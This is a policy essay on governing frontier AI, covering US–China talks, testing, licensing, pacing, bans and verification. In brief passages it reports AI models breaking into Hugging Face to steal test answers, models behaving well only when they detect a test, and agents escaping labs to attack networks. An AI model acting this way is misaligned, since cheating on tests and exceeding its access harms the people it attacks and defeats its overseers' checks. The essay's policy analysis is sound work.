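If talk of extinction had come to dominate policy, it should appear in official documents. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) looked for the effects of securitisation in EU, American and Chinese texts from 2023 to 2025, including the AI Act, Joe Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They used a computer to link terms that appeared within 15 words of each other more often than chance would predict, then measured which terms had the most links and which were most closely associated with "safety".

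| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most connected term | high risk | risk | 安全 (safety or security) |
| Most influential term, judged by links to other well-connected terms | conformity assessment | education | generated content |
| Term closest to "safety" | health | robustness | stability |

Neither extinction nor loss of control is among the top five terms on any of these measures. The EU's documents lead to certificates and paperwork, and China's to labels on AI-generated content, none of which are emergency responses. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three powers use the same words for different things, and that cooperation fails because they are not regulating the same thing.

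The data support the first half of this conclusion better than the second. The same word can appear alongside different words because one text is a statute and another is a diplomatic initiative. The EU also took a phrase about control from the Bletchley Declaration, which China had signed, so some shared meaning survives translation. The most recent texts are from 2025, before the break-ins that led many governments to talk about control.

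The broadest count is *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026), which searched 205 countries and territories, found 95 published national AI strategies and coded 74 of them for their goals, approaches and principles. Of the coded strategies, 71 supported national research and 68 supported the ethical use of AI. Countries also agreed strongly on economic competitiveness but differed over human rights and public participation. Newer strategies give more weight to safety frameworks, access to computing power and control of data.

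That count does not show how many governments accept that AI poses an existential risk, and nobody seems to have published one that does. Part of the difficulty is deciding what to count. *Worldwide AI ethics*, which coded 200 guidelines, lists existential risks both under purely long-term problems and under problems that mix the short and long term. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses a stricter rule. It treats loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction as dangers specific to general-purpose AI, and counts a provision only if it addresses such a danger rather than just mentioning it as background. The stricter rule is a better way to measure policy, because a minister can mention extinction in a foreword without obliging anyone to act.

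Some governments have said too little to analyse statistically. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) found only 35 suitable speeches and statements from African governments and the African Union between 2023 and 2026, so the researchers read each one in full.

### Does it serve the leading companies?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. The worry here is that frightening warnings lead to rules that only the richest developers can meet. A $5 million annual audit would take half the revenue of a company that earns $10 million, but only 0.05% of the revenue of one that earns $10 billion.

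Legislators can avoid the simplest version of this problem by exempting small developers, as California's did when they set a revenue threshold for safety frameworks. Exemptions don't prevent subtler forms of capture, however. For example, a developer that releases its weights openly could not comply with a seemingly neutral rule that every developer must be able to shut down its model. That rule would favour OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to models on their own servers, over companies that compete by giving models away, though it might still be a good rule on safety grounds.

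The usual reply to the capture objection is that company leaders have asked for checks on themselves. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that the big technology companies could not be trusted to guarantee the safety of their systems (Lederer, 2023, *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted*). Anthropic was still a start-up, and expensive rules would have hurt it more than Google or Microsoft. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei made similar appeals in September 2026, when their companies were among the leaders and could afford almost any test.

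These requests show that the executives will accept some outside scrutiny, or at least see an advantage in asking for it, but not that their companies would accept a regulator that could block a model. Altman and Amodei asked the Council mainly for common standards, incident reports and ways to verify what models can do. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio said that developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe both to train and to deploy, and called for compulsory liability insurance. Insurers would have a financial reason to examine models closely, although none could pay out after an extinction. A company would give much better evidence of its sincerity by supporting these measures, and continuing to support them after a regulator had blocked one of its models, than by making speeches.

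Bengio acknowledged to the Council that many people suspected "a marketing stunt", but he said independent experts had confirmed the dangerous behaviour, so nobody had to rely on the companies' claims. Large developers also disagree with one another. Meta's leaders did not sign the 2023 extinction statement, and Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, which suggests that fear of AI does not clearly benefit every large developer. Concern about regulatory capture is a strong reason to keep companies from drafting the rules, but it gives little reason to doubt the danger.

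### The atom and the algorithm

Jean-Noël Barrot's call to regulate AI "just as with the atom back then" is the best-known recent comparison between AI and nuclear technology. In the same speech to the Security Council, according to Borenstein and Peltz, he also compared AI to HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The danger of atomic energy lies in how people use it, not in the technology acting against them as HAL does. Barrot's October essay on the meeting is closer to the HAL comparison, because in it he recalls that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the exercise they had been set.

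Others have also compared AI to nuclear weapons. According to the Stimson Center, South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, told the Council in 2025 that the UN's central concern at its founding had been how to manage nuclear weapons. His chronology is slightly off, since governments signed the UN Charter weeks before the first atomic test, but the General Assembly's first resolution did set up a commission on atomic energy. In October 2026 Pascal Lamy, a former head of the World Trade Organization, called AI "a bit like the nuclear bomb" and asked for international agreements, in LCP's *L’intelligence artificielle, c’est un peu comme la bombe nucléaire* (2026).

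AI and nuclear technology are alike in several ways. Both have peaceful and military uses, a few countries took an early lead in each, and an accident with either can harm people across a border. Some of the scientists who made each technology possible later warned about it. Nuclear technology depends on enriched uranium or plutonium and AI depends on advanced chips, all of which are hard to make.

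Three differences make AI harder to control:

- **Private developers.** Governments built the first atomic bombs and owned the material, so they could negotiate over things they held. Companies build most frontier AI, and a government that signs a treaty must then pass or use domestic law to make them comply.
- **Copyable software.** Inspectors can weigh uranium, and a bomb given away is a bomb lost. Somebody who steals a model's weights leaves the original in place and can make any number of copies.
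- **Civilian use.** Hardly anyone would miss a warhead, but more than a billion people use AI. The same model can help a hospital repair its software and help a criminal attack it, so a ban on the dangerous ability may remove a useful one, and poorer countries fear they would lose access first.

Reactors, aircraft and medicines are therefore better models than the bomb for some purposes. Private companies make or run many of them under licence for civilian customers, and Bengio used all three as examples. In 2023 António Guterres supported calls for a UN body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's civil aviation agency or its climate science panel, according to The Express Tribune's *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks*. The UN has since created a scientific panel, the least intrusive of the three models. The atomic agency did not open until 1957, twelve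 years after Hiroshima, which is discouraging if AI will change greatly within two or three years.

Governments could find it easier to agree on loss of control than on nuclear weapons, because an AI system that its owner cannot control endangers the owner as well and does not protect it from attack. A country with nuclear weapons can hope that they will deter an attack, so giving them up may leave it less safe. If Washington and Beijing both believed that a certain kind of AI system would escape its makers' control, neither would gain by building it first. Comparing AI to the bomb hides this shared interest by encouraging officials to think of the most dangerous systems as weapons worth having.

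## What governments should ask of one another

If an uncontrollable AI system endangers its owner as much as anyone else, rival governments could all gain from mutual restraint. Proposals range from joint research, which almost every government accepts, to a treaty banning superintelligence, which no major AI power has endorsed. In general, the measures that are easiest to agree on would do the least about a model that had escaped its developer's control.

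### Sharing knowledge

Joint research requires the least of governments. They fund work on controlling AI, nominate scientists to a common panel and publish its findings. The leaders at Seoul endorsed such cooperation in a statement reproduced by the Prime Minister of Canada, and China has since welcomed the UN's scientific panel. Research alone doesn't prevent accidents, but the stricter measures depend on it, because an inspector cannot confirm that a model is under control if nobody knows how to control one. Safety is also a small field. A group of leading AI scientists estimated in 2024 that it accounted for only 1 to 3% of AI publications, according to the University of Oxford.

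This research costs governments little. Britain's Alignment Project is distributing £15 million, while four American companies planned to spend tens of thousands of times as much on infrastructure in 2026. The main objection is that making models easier to steer also makes them easier to sell. For example, safety researchers helped develop the practice of training models on people's ratings of their answers, one of the techniques that turned raw language models into ChatGPT. Governments can reduce this problem by paying for work that companies have less reason to fund, such as detecting deception or rehearsing shutdowns.

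Common test methods require a bit more from governments. To develop one, testing institutes in several countries choose an ability to measure, write one procedure, run it on the same model and compare results until they can explain any differences. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* reported that the ministers at Seoul promised to develop compatible testing regimes. The international network of institutes has begun the work. A shared method would stop a developer from choosing the most lenient tester, and could save it from repeating a test in every country. The institutes would have to keep revising their procedures as models improve.

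The drawback of a standard test is that every country would miss the same problems. If a model detects the test and behaves well during it, ten governments will be wrongly reassured instead of one. The institutes could agree on how to report results while each keeps some of its test questions secret and different from the others'. They could then check their predictions against how models behave in ordinary use.

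Incident reporting would work in four steps:

1. Governments agree on what counts as an incident, including near misses.
2. A developer that discovers one tells its own regulator by a fixed deadline.
3. The regulator warns any other country whose people or computers the incident affected.
4. A common office collects the reports and publishes lessons without revealing how to repeat an attack.

Britain, the signatories of both calls and all four people who briefed the Security Council in September want some version of this. The United States and China have also made their narrow deal. The Australian government heard about the Medicare breach some three months late. A 72-hour rule might have prevented most of that delay if OpenAI had noticed the breach promptly.

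Reports can embarrass a company and expose weaknesses in its security. More seriously, a company that searches hard for failures will have more to report than one that doesn't, so a reporting rule could discourage searching. Aviation deals with this by keeping accident investigations separate from decisions about blame, and many countries protect pilots who report their own mistakes. AI regulators could similarly punish a late or missing report more heavily than the incident itself.

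### Testing, licensing and pacing

Independent testing before release can expose a dangerous model before the public gets it. The developer gives outside evaluators access to the model and enough time to look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, then fixes what they find. The Call for Control asks for compulsory testing. The American version provides 30 days of early access, but it is voluntary and gives officials no power to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported.

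Compulsory testing would delay some releases by weeks and require companies to trust outsiders with valuable secrets. It would also come too late for a model that escapes during development, which is a good reason to test earlier, before a company uses a model in its own research.

A licensing rule makes a developer wait for permission when nobody is sure a model is safe, whereas a testing rule usually lets it go ahead unless somebody finds a reason to stop it and has the power to do so. A developer would apply for a licence before a large training run, present evidence that it could contain and shut down the model, accept conditions, and apply again before release. A regulator could later withdraw the licence.

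Yoshua Bengio asked the Security Council for licensing in September. The next day, in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026), the head of the Future of Life Institute, asked every country to require licences before both development and release. He also asked for executives to be criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm, and for countries to keep companies that fail basic safety requirements out of their markets. Market exclusion would give countries without frontier developers some leverage, though not over a model that a company never sells.

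Licensing could stop a careless developer before an accident. It also creates delays and favours companies that can afford lawyers, and officials may block useful products by mistake. The hardest problem is deciding what evidence should be enough for a licence. Aguirre wants companies to "guarantee" that their systems are controllable and safe. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says developers cannot yet guarantee how their agents will behave, so a regulator that insisted on a guarantee would have to refuse every frontier company. A more lenient regulator would be granting licences based on documents that don't establish safety. Regulators could start with what they can already check, such as whether the company protects the model's weights from theft, whether its test environment is cut off from the internet and whether its shutdown procedure works. They could demand more as the science improves.

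No large government, Britain included, has asked others to license frontier models.

Pacing means slowing or timing frontier development so that safety work can keep up. In a workable version, governments and companies would agree on a level of AI capability that triggers a pause. Any developer that reached it would stop training stronger models, and stop using the new model to build a successor, until evaluators found the safeguards adequate.

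In July, employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international efforts to manage the speed of AI development, which they said might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" (Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). In September, Dario Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown. António Guterres also called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address to world leaders.

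METR found that the length of task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that trend continues, a six-month pause would postpone roughly a threefold increase, which could be a substantial gain. But it would also delay by six months whatever better models would have done for medicine or cyber defence, and a company that kept working in secret could overtake the ones that stopped. The leading developers could address that risk by stopping only if their closest rivals do and resuming if anyone cheats, but the agreement would then depend on detecting cheating.

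Companies would keep buying chips and developing ideas during a pause, so progress might jump when it ended. It would therefore be better to end a pause when developers meet agreed safety conditions than on a fixed date, which they could wait for without making anything safer.

### An institution and a ban

An international institution could run several of these measures. Norway and Finland want governments to explore one that would write standards, help check compliance and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. The main benefit would be less confusion, because officials would know in advance whom to call and which test to trust. The institution would cost little compared with what the industry spends. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for comparison, has a regular budget of roughly €400 million a year.

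Michael Kratsios objects that powerful interests could capture such a body. That would be a strong reason not to let it decide who may train a model, but it is a much weaker objection to a body that can only set standards, check facts and call meetings, because whoever captured it would gain less power. A bigger problem is that negotiators can take years to write a treaty, so governments would do better to start by giving the existing network of testing institutes a permanent staff and more members.

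A treaty banning superintelligence would require the most of governments. They would have to define the systems they wanted to forbid, make building them a crime under their own laws, monitor the largest computing sites and agree on how to respond to a suspected breach. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, calls for a prohibition now, without "waiting for another warning shot". An October 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute also called for a prohibition, to last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and strong public support for doing so.

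A ban on building superintelligence would, if it held, do more than any other measure to prevent such a system from causing human extinction. It would also give up whatever good the system could do, which might be a great deal if it could cure diseases that kill millions of people. How attractive a ban looks depends mostly on how likely one thinks extinction is.

The best objection to a treaty banning superintelligence is that nobody can define it precisely until it exists. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids a similar problem by defining weapons partly by purpose, so it covers a new poison made to kill people but not the same chemical used to make plastics. That approach fails for superintelligence, because a system could be dangerous even if its developers only wanted to cure cancer. Supporters can reply that a treaty could ban an earlier step, such as recursive self-improvement, which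 Aguirre wants halted. But companies already use AI for much of their research, so negotiators would still have to decide how much human involvement is enough. They could probably agree on a rule, such as requiring a person to approve every new training run, but a determined company could reduce that approval to a formality.

Some campaigners prefer a list of narrower prohibitions. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, cites dangers including engineered pandemics, large-scale manipulation and the loss of meaningful human control. More than 200 people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates, two former heads of state and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. They wanted governments to have red lines in place by the end of 2026, but with less than four weeks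 left, governments have not agreed on any.

### Parliamentarians who want more than their governments

Some legislators have gone further than their ministers. By December 2025, more than a hundred British parliamentarians had backed a ControlAI campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, a weaker request than a ban. Burnham has since made human control central to his G20 plans, but he has not proposed banning anything.

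Canadian parliamentarians campaigned for a ban in June 2026, but their government has not adopted one. Prime Minister Mark Carney signed the Call for Control in September and the Paris Call in November, neither of which includes a ban, a pause or a licence.

Members of parliament who sign a campaign statement commit only themselves, so a foreign diplomat should not count their signatures as British or Canadian policy. The campaigns still matter, because legislators can press ministers in committee, propose amendments and later become ministers themselves.

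### Where the governments stand

In the table, "silent" means the main official texts and speeches contain no clear request either way. The column for UN officials covers Guterres and Volker Türk, the human rights commissioner.

| Measure | Britain | Call for Control group | United States | China | UN officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared science | Support | Support | Support, mainly through testing institutes | Support | Support |
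| Common test methods | Support | Support | Support, if voluntary | Partial: wants compatible standards but is outside the network | Support |
| Incident reporting | Support | Support | Partial: narrow deal with China | Partial: narrow deal with the US | Support |
| Independent testing before release | Support, so far without a law | Support, and compulsory | Voluntary only | Silent abroad; assesses public services at home | Partial: want states to verify what AI can do |
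| Licensing | Silent | Silent | Opposed | Silent | Silent |
| Agreed pacing | Silent | Silent | Opposed | Silent | Support, with conditions |
| International institution | Silent on a new body | Support exploring one | Opposed | Support within the UN; also founded its own | Support |
| Treaty banning superintelligence | Silent | Silent | Opposed | Silent | Silent |

No government in the table opposes shared science, common methods or incident reports. They could agree on all three in 2027 without changing their stated positions much.

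The United States is the only government that openly opposes licensing, pacing and a ban, but no other government has asked for them, and it is harder to tell why. Chinese or British officials may also dislike these measures and find it convenient to let the United States take the blame for blocking them. If an American president dropped the objection, other governments would have to state their own positions.

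### Four existing bodies, and a fifth

Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and former chair of The Elders, a group of retired leaders, has compared the arrival of AI to the start of the nuclear age in 1945. Campaigners and officials often propose copying an existing international body, but the bodies they suggest have quite different powers.

| Body | What it can do | What it cannot do | What AI proposals borrow |
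|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Assess published research; governments approve its main summaries line by line | Set rules or tell a state what policy to adopt | The UN's scientific panel on AI |
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Adopt technical standards and audit how national regulators apply them | Ground an aircraft or fine an airline | Common standards and test methods |
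| IAEA | Inspect nuclear material and sites under agreements with states; report breaches to the Security Council | Inspect a state without its consent, or punish it | The verification role in the Call for Control |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Check that members destroy banned weapons; inspect chemical plants; make a surprise inspection when one member accuses another | Punish a member by force | The combination of a ban and inspections |

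The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the easiest precedent to copy, and the UN has already partly copied it. But good science doesn't guarantee action. Emissions have kept rising since the IPCC began publishing assessments in 1990.

ICAO, the aviation body, may be the most useful precedent for AI products. It checks whether each country's regulator is competent and leaves that regulator to inspect the airlines. Countries can then refuse aircraft from a state whose regulator falls short, which gives that state a strong reason to improve. An AI equivalent could audit American, Chinese and British testers, and other countries could accept the models those testers had passed. Poorer countries would gain a check on safety without building a large institute themselves. The arrangement would give other countries no leverage over a model that never leaves the company, because they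 would have no product to refuse.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects activity inside countries, which is closer to what governments would need for a secret or internal AI model. Its record is mixed. Iraq ran a nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the agency later gained wider rights of access. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb. The IAEA can detect and report a breach, but the UN Security Council then has to agree on what to do.

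The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) shows that states can verify a ban on something private industry could make. By 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. But Syria used chemical weapons after joining, and members did not use their strongest tool, the surprise inspection, for at least the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because accusing another government can do so much diplomatic harm. Having led the OPCW from 2010 to 2018, Ahmet Üzümcü is an informed advocate for this approach. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) cites nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that governments have managed before.

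Infectious disease may be the best comparison for thresholds, though it is less familiar. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak could become an international emergency. The organisation's director-general can then convene experts, declare an emergency and recommend measures. This is very close to what the Call for Control signatories want when a model crosses a threshold. It also has the same weakness, because the recommendations aren't binding, and many governments ignored the advice on travel restrictions early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

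### A model crosses the threshold

Governments have not yet agreed on a threshold, but suppose they chose the ability to carry out most AI research without human help. An American company tests a new model and finds that it has this ability. The company has no plans to release the model, but its researchers want to use it immediately to build the next one.

The Call for Control says the company's safety protocol should include independent evaluation before deployment, but the company could argue that using the model in its own laboratory is not deployment. It might not have to tell anyone either, because the Call asks for reports of "serious safety incidents", and passing a test is not an incident. The Paris Call fits better because it also mentions "material precursor signals of serious harm", but its signatories only recognise the value of sharing them. If the proposed institution did learn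 of the result, it could confirm it and bring governments together, but nothing in the Call would stop the company from using the model while they discussed it.

Under the Manchester Compact, openness should bring the result to governments sooner. Independent experts, perhaps from AISI, would examine the model and judge whether people could tell when it was going wrong and step in. Given what AISI has written about current safety methods, it would probably answer that it could not be sure. Burnham's principle is that humans must always keep control, so the natural conclusion would be to stop using the model. But the four guardrails make nobody responsible for ordering this. Burnham could call the company's chief executive, as he did with Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in November, but he has no legal power over a laboratory in California, and the Compact is still a proposal.

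Present American policy is already in operation, so it is easier to trace:

1. **The government's review.** Officials decide which models qualify by using classified benchmarks, as Mullick (2026), in *Trump order sets AI security benchmarks*, reported. The review is mainly about cyber attacks, so a model that was brilliant at research but no better at hacking might not qualify. The 30 days of early access also come before a release, and this company is not planning one.
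2. **The company's own controls.** Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks both, and a committee of independent directors hears from all of them.
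3. **The board's decision.** The directors must make sure the company fixes the problems its auditors identify. The accord does not oblige them to stop using a model because it has become very capable, or to tell another government.
4. **Emergency action.** If officials learned of the model and were alarmed enough, they could try to use national security powers, as they did against Anthropic in June.

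The accord is better than the older voluntary commitments in one respect, because it covers training as well as release. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei, who signed it, said it was only "a start". The accord leaves open whether its measures will later become law. State law adds little, because California's summaries of internal risks are normally due only every three months, and a model could do a good deal of work on its successor in that time.

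In all three cases, the company decides what happens during the first days or weeks, when the model may be speeding up research fastest, and it would still do so even with more meetings and better audits.

Governments could ask one another to require a short standstill when a developer's model crosses an agreed threshold. The developer would have to notify its regulator within a day or so and stop using the model for AI research until independent testers have reported. Thirty days would be a reasonable first limit on the standstill, and the US government already asks companies for that much time before a release, though compliance is voluntary. The regulator would tell other governments that a model had crossed the threshold without revealing how the company built it. Each country would enforce the rule on its own companies, so Congress would keep its authority over American developers and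 no international body could halt a training run.

The company would lose up to a month on one model. Competitors below the threshold could use that month to catch up, but they would face the same standstill when they reached it. A company might also avoid running the test, so regulators would have to require testing at fixed points in development.

If the testers were still unsure after 30 days, governments would have to choose between letting the company continue and keeping the model switched off until the company produced better evidence. Keeping it off would amount to licensing, which the United States now opposes. But licensing would be easier to accept for the rare model that crosses an agreed threshold than for every model a company wants to train.

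## Whether rivals can agree and check each other

Any serious limit on frontier AI would have to cover the United States and China, and each would want to know that the other was complying. So far they have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about incidents. Neither has accepted a limit on what its companies may build or given the other a way to check.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

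| Meeting | What the governments said about AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | They exchanged views on its risks | No joint statement |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement |
| Beijing, May 2026 | They would hold talks between governments | Each side announced it separately |
| Washington, September 2026 | They would hold an AI dialogue and set up a channel for incidents | Both governments published matching texts, with no rules for the channel |
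| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should take part in major military decisions that use AI | An American minister's account; the Chinese report does not mention it |

The talks between the US and China in Geneva went badly. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame a mismatch between the delegations. The US sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted towards politics and trade.

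Joe Biden and Xi Jinping did better that November, when both said that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. As MacCarthy and Schonander point out, neither leader made his country's restraint depend on the other's. Officials negotiated when and how to announce a policy that each side already preferred. The statement is therefore easy to keep, but it is weak evidence that the two countries could agree on anything that required either to give up something it wanted.

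Talks resumed after Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A month earlier, Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model could find unknown software flaws, and withheld the model from the public. Chinese officials at first suspected hype, then began to worry that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed, according to Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*.

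Trump left Beijing without signing anything on AI. The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* quotes him saying the two leaders had discussed "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, spoke of a protocol to keep models away from non-state groups, but China's foreign ministry confirmed only that there would be a dialogue.

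On 20 September Bessent proposed an alert system to the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, and kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). AI executives made similar requests to the Security Council three days later, so their appeal did not prompt the proposal. Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, and both governments published the results within about a day.

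China and the United States agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The American wording, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the Chinese, is nearly the same but replaces "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese government did not use it.

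Neither government's wording on AI supports the ChinaTechNews.com headline that compares the channel to a nuclear hotline, or the reports on some websites that pacts have been signed. The two governments have not published a definition of an incident, a deadline for reporting one or the name of an office that would take the call.

The status of the November understanding is even less certain. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for coordination on AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions or any new agreement. Neither side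 has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

### What an alert would do

The incident channel could still be valuable. If an agent escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese port's computers, officials in Beijing would see an attack from American servers and might retaliate. A quick call from Washington could persuade them that it was an accident, especially if the laboratory also sent them a way to recognise and block the agent. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent similarly described the purpose of the dialogue as preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems".

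For this to work, the company has to notice the escape and report it to the US government, although no general federal law on AI requires it to. American officials then have to admit the failure to a rival, and someone in Beijing has to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The two militaries agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", so they seem to recognise the problem.

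ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reports that the proposed alerts cover incidents that could threaten national security. That might leave out an escape that did little damage but revealed a new ability. A rival would find a warning about such an escape useful, and the company's government would have a reason to keep it secret.

### When restraint pays

A simple game shows why two governments might cooperate in one situation and race in another. Each chooses whether to restrain its frontier developers or let them race. A country that races alone gains a lead worth 10, and its rival loses 30 by falling behind. If both race, neither gets ahead. Each country that races also adds to the chance of a disaster in which both would lose 1,000. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

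The table shows the result for one government, which the other faces in mirror image.

| Risk of disaster each racing country adds | Both restrain | It races alone | Its rival races alone | Both race | Its best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | +9 | −31 | −2 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 2% | 0 | −10 | −50 | −40 | Do the same as the rival |
| 5% | 0 | −40 | −80 | −100 | Restrain, whatever the rival does |

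When the added risk is 0.1%, the governments face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and end up with a payoff of −2, although both would be better off at 0. At 2% each government does best by doing what the other does. This is an assurance game, in which each side will cooperate if it is sure enough that the other will too. At 5% a government should restrain its companies even if its rival does not.

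Verification has to be very good to deter cheating in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose inspectors have a probability *q* of catching a secret race early enough for the other country to start racing too. The expected value of cheating is 9(1 − *q*) − 2*q* = 9 − 11*q*, so cheating is worse than complying only when *q* is above 9/11, or about 82%.

The assurance game requires much less. If *r* is the chance that the rival is secretly racing, restraint has an expected payoff of −50*r* and racing has one of −10 − 30*r*, so restraint is better as long as *r* is below 50%. A government that fears disaster therefore only needs to think its rival is more likely than not to be complying, and a fairly crude inspection system might persuade it of that.

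The two governments may also disagree about the risk. If Washington puts it at 0.1% and Beijing at 2%, Washington races and Beijing races in response. Trump's dismissal of extinction risk suggests that his estimate is low, so a treaty based on shared fear would have to wait until he or a successor took the risk more seriously. The game also treats each country as a single player, although several companies within each country are racing one another.

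### What inspectors could detect

Researchers have proposed four main ways to check compliance with an agreement on frontier AI. The timing estimates below are rough and assume that governments want the system to work.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and data centre accounting | Large sites and unexplained purchases | Smuggled or home-made chips, and what any chip is computing | A basic register in about a year; a reliable count of existing chips later |
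| Inspection | Extra machines at a declared site, or suspicious wiring and power use | Sites that inspectors don't know about | About a year after governments agree on access |
| Records of training runs | False statements about how a developer trained a model | Training on hidden chips | Several years before the records could withstand a determined state |
| Supervised testing | Dangerous abilities in the model under test | Other models, and abilities that a model conceals | Now for willing companies; a year or two for rival states |

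Chip accounting relies on the fact that few companies can make advanced AI chips. Officials record who buys each chip and where it goes, then compare those records with factory output, electricity use and satellite images. American export rules already include a small version of this. When the US government cleared about ten Chinese companies in May to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, it required a US-based laboratory to verify every shipment, The Next Web reported.

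Some arithmetic shows what such a register could catch. An H200 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that capacity. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in several American laws, would take about 32,000 chips three months. With cooling, they would draw roughly 45 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites and an electricity company. Each cleared Chinese company could buy up to 75,000 of the chips, enough to finish the same run in about 39 days.

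A training run of 10^25 operations would need only about 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts, and would fit in an ordinary data centre. Chip accounting is therefore useful against the largest secret projects, but becomes less so as developers learn to do more with less computation. Remote access is another gap, because a Chinese company can rent computing power in a third country without owning a chip. In November the US Commerce Department moved to restrict this.

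Inspectors can use training records to check what the chips are doing. The developer saves a snapshot of the model at regular intervals, along with the code and data that led from each snapshot to the next. Inspectors then pick some intervals at random, rerun the training and check that they get nearly the same result. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed an influential version in 2023 in which the chips themselves would log snapshots, to make it harder for a developer to omit a training run from its records.

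Sampling makes this less work than it sounds. If a developer has divided a run into 1,000 intervals and faked 50 of them, inspectors who rerun 60 at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. But the method cannot detect a run the developer carried out on chips the inspectors have never seen.

Testing would take place in a secure room, where evaluators from both countries, or from a neutral one, could question the model without copying its weights. The methods work best together. If chip accounting, inspection and training records each had an independent 60% chance of exposing a secret project, together they would expose it about 94% of the time, above the 82% in the game. In reality the chances are not independent, because a well-hidden site could evade all three at once. Spies and whistleblowers would therefore be a useful addition.

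A standstill at a capability threshold would be harder to check than a limit on training, because it would require a company to stop using its new model for AI research. The company could do that research on the same chips it uses to serve customers. To tell the two uses apart, inspectors would need to see some of what people were asking the model to do, which companies would be very reluctant to show a foreign government.

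### Would rivals cheat?

American officials who expect China to cheat can point to the dispute over distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique in talks in July 2026.

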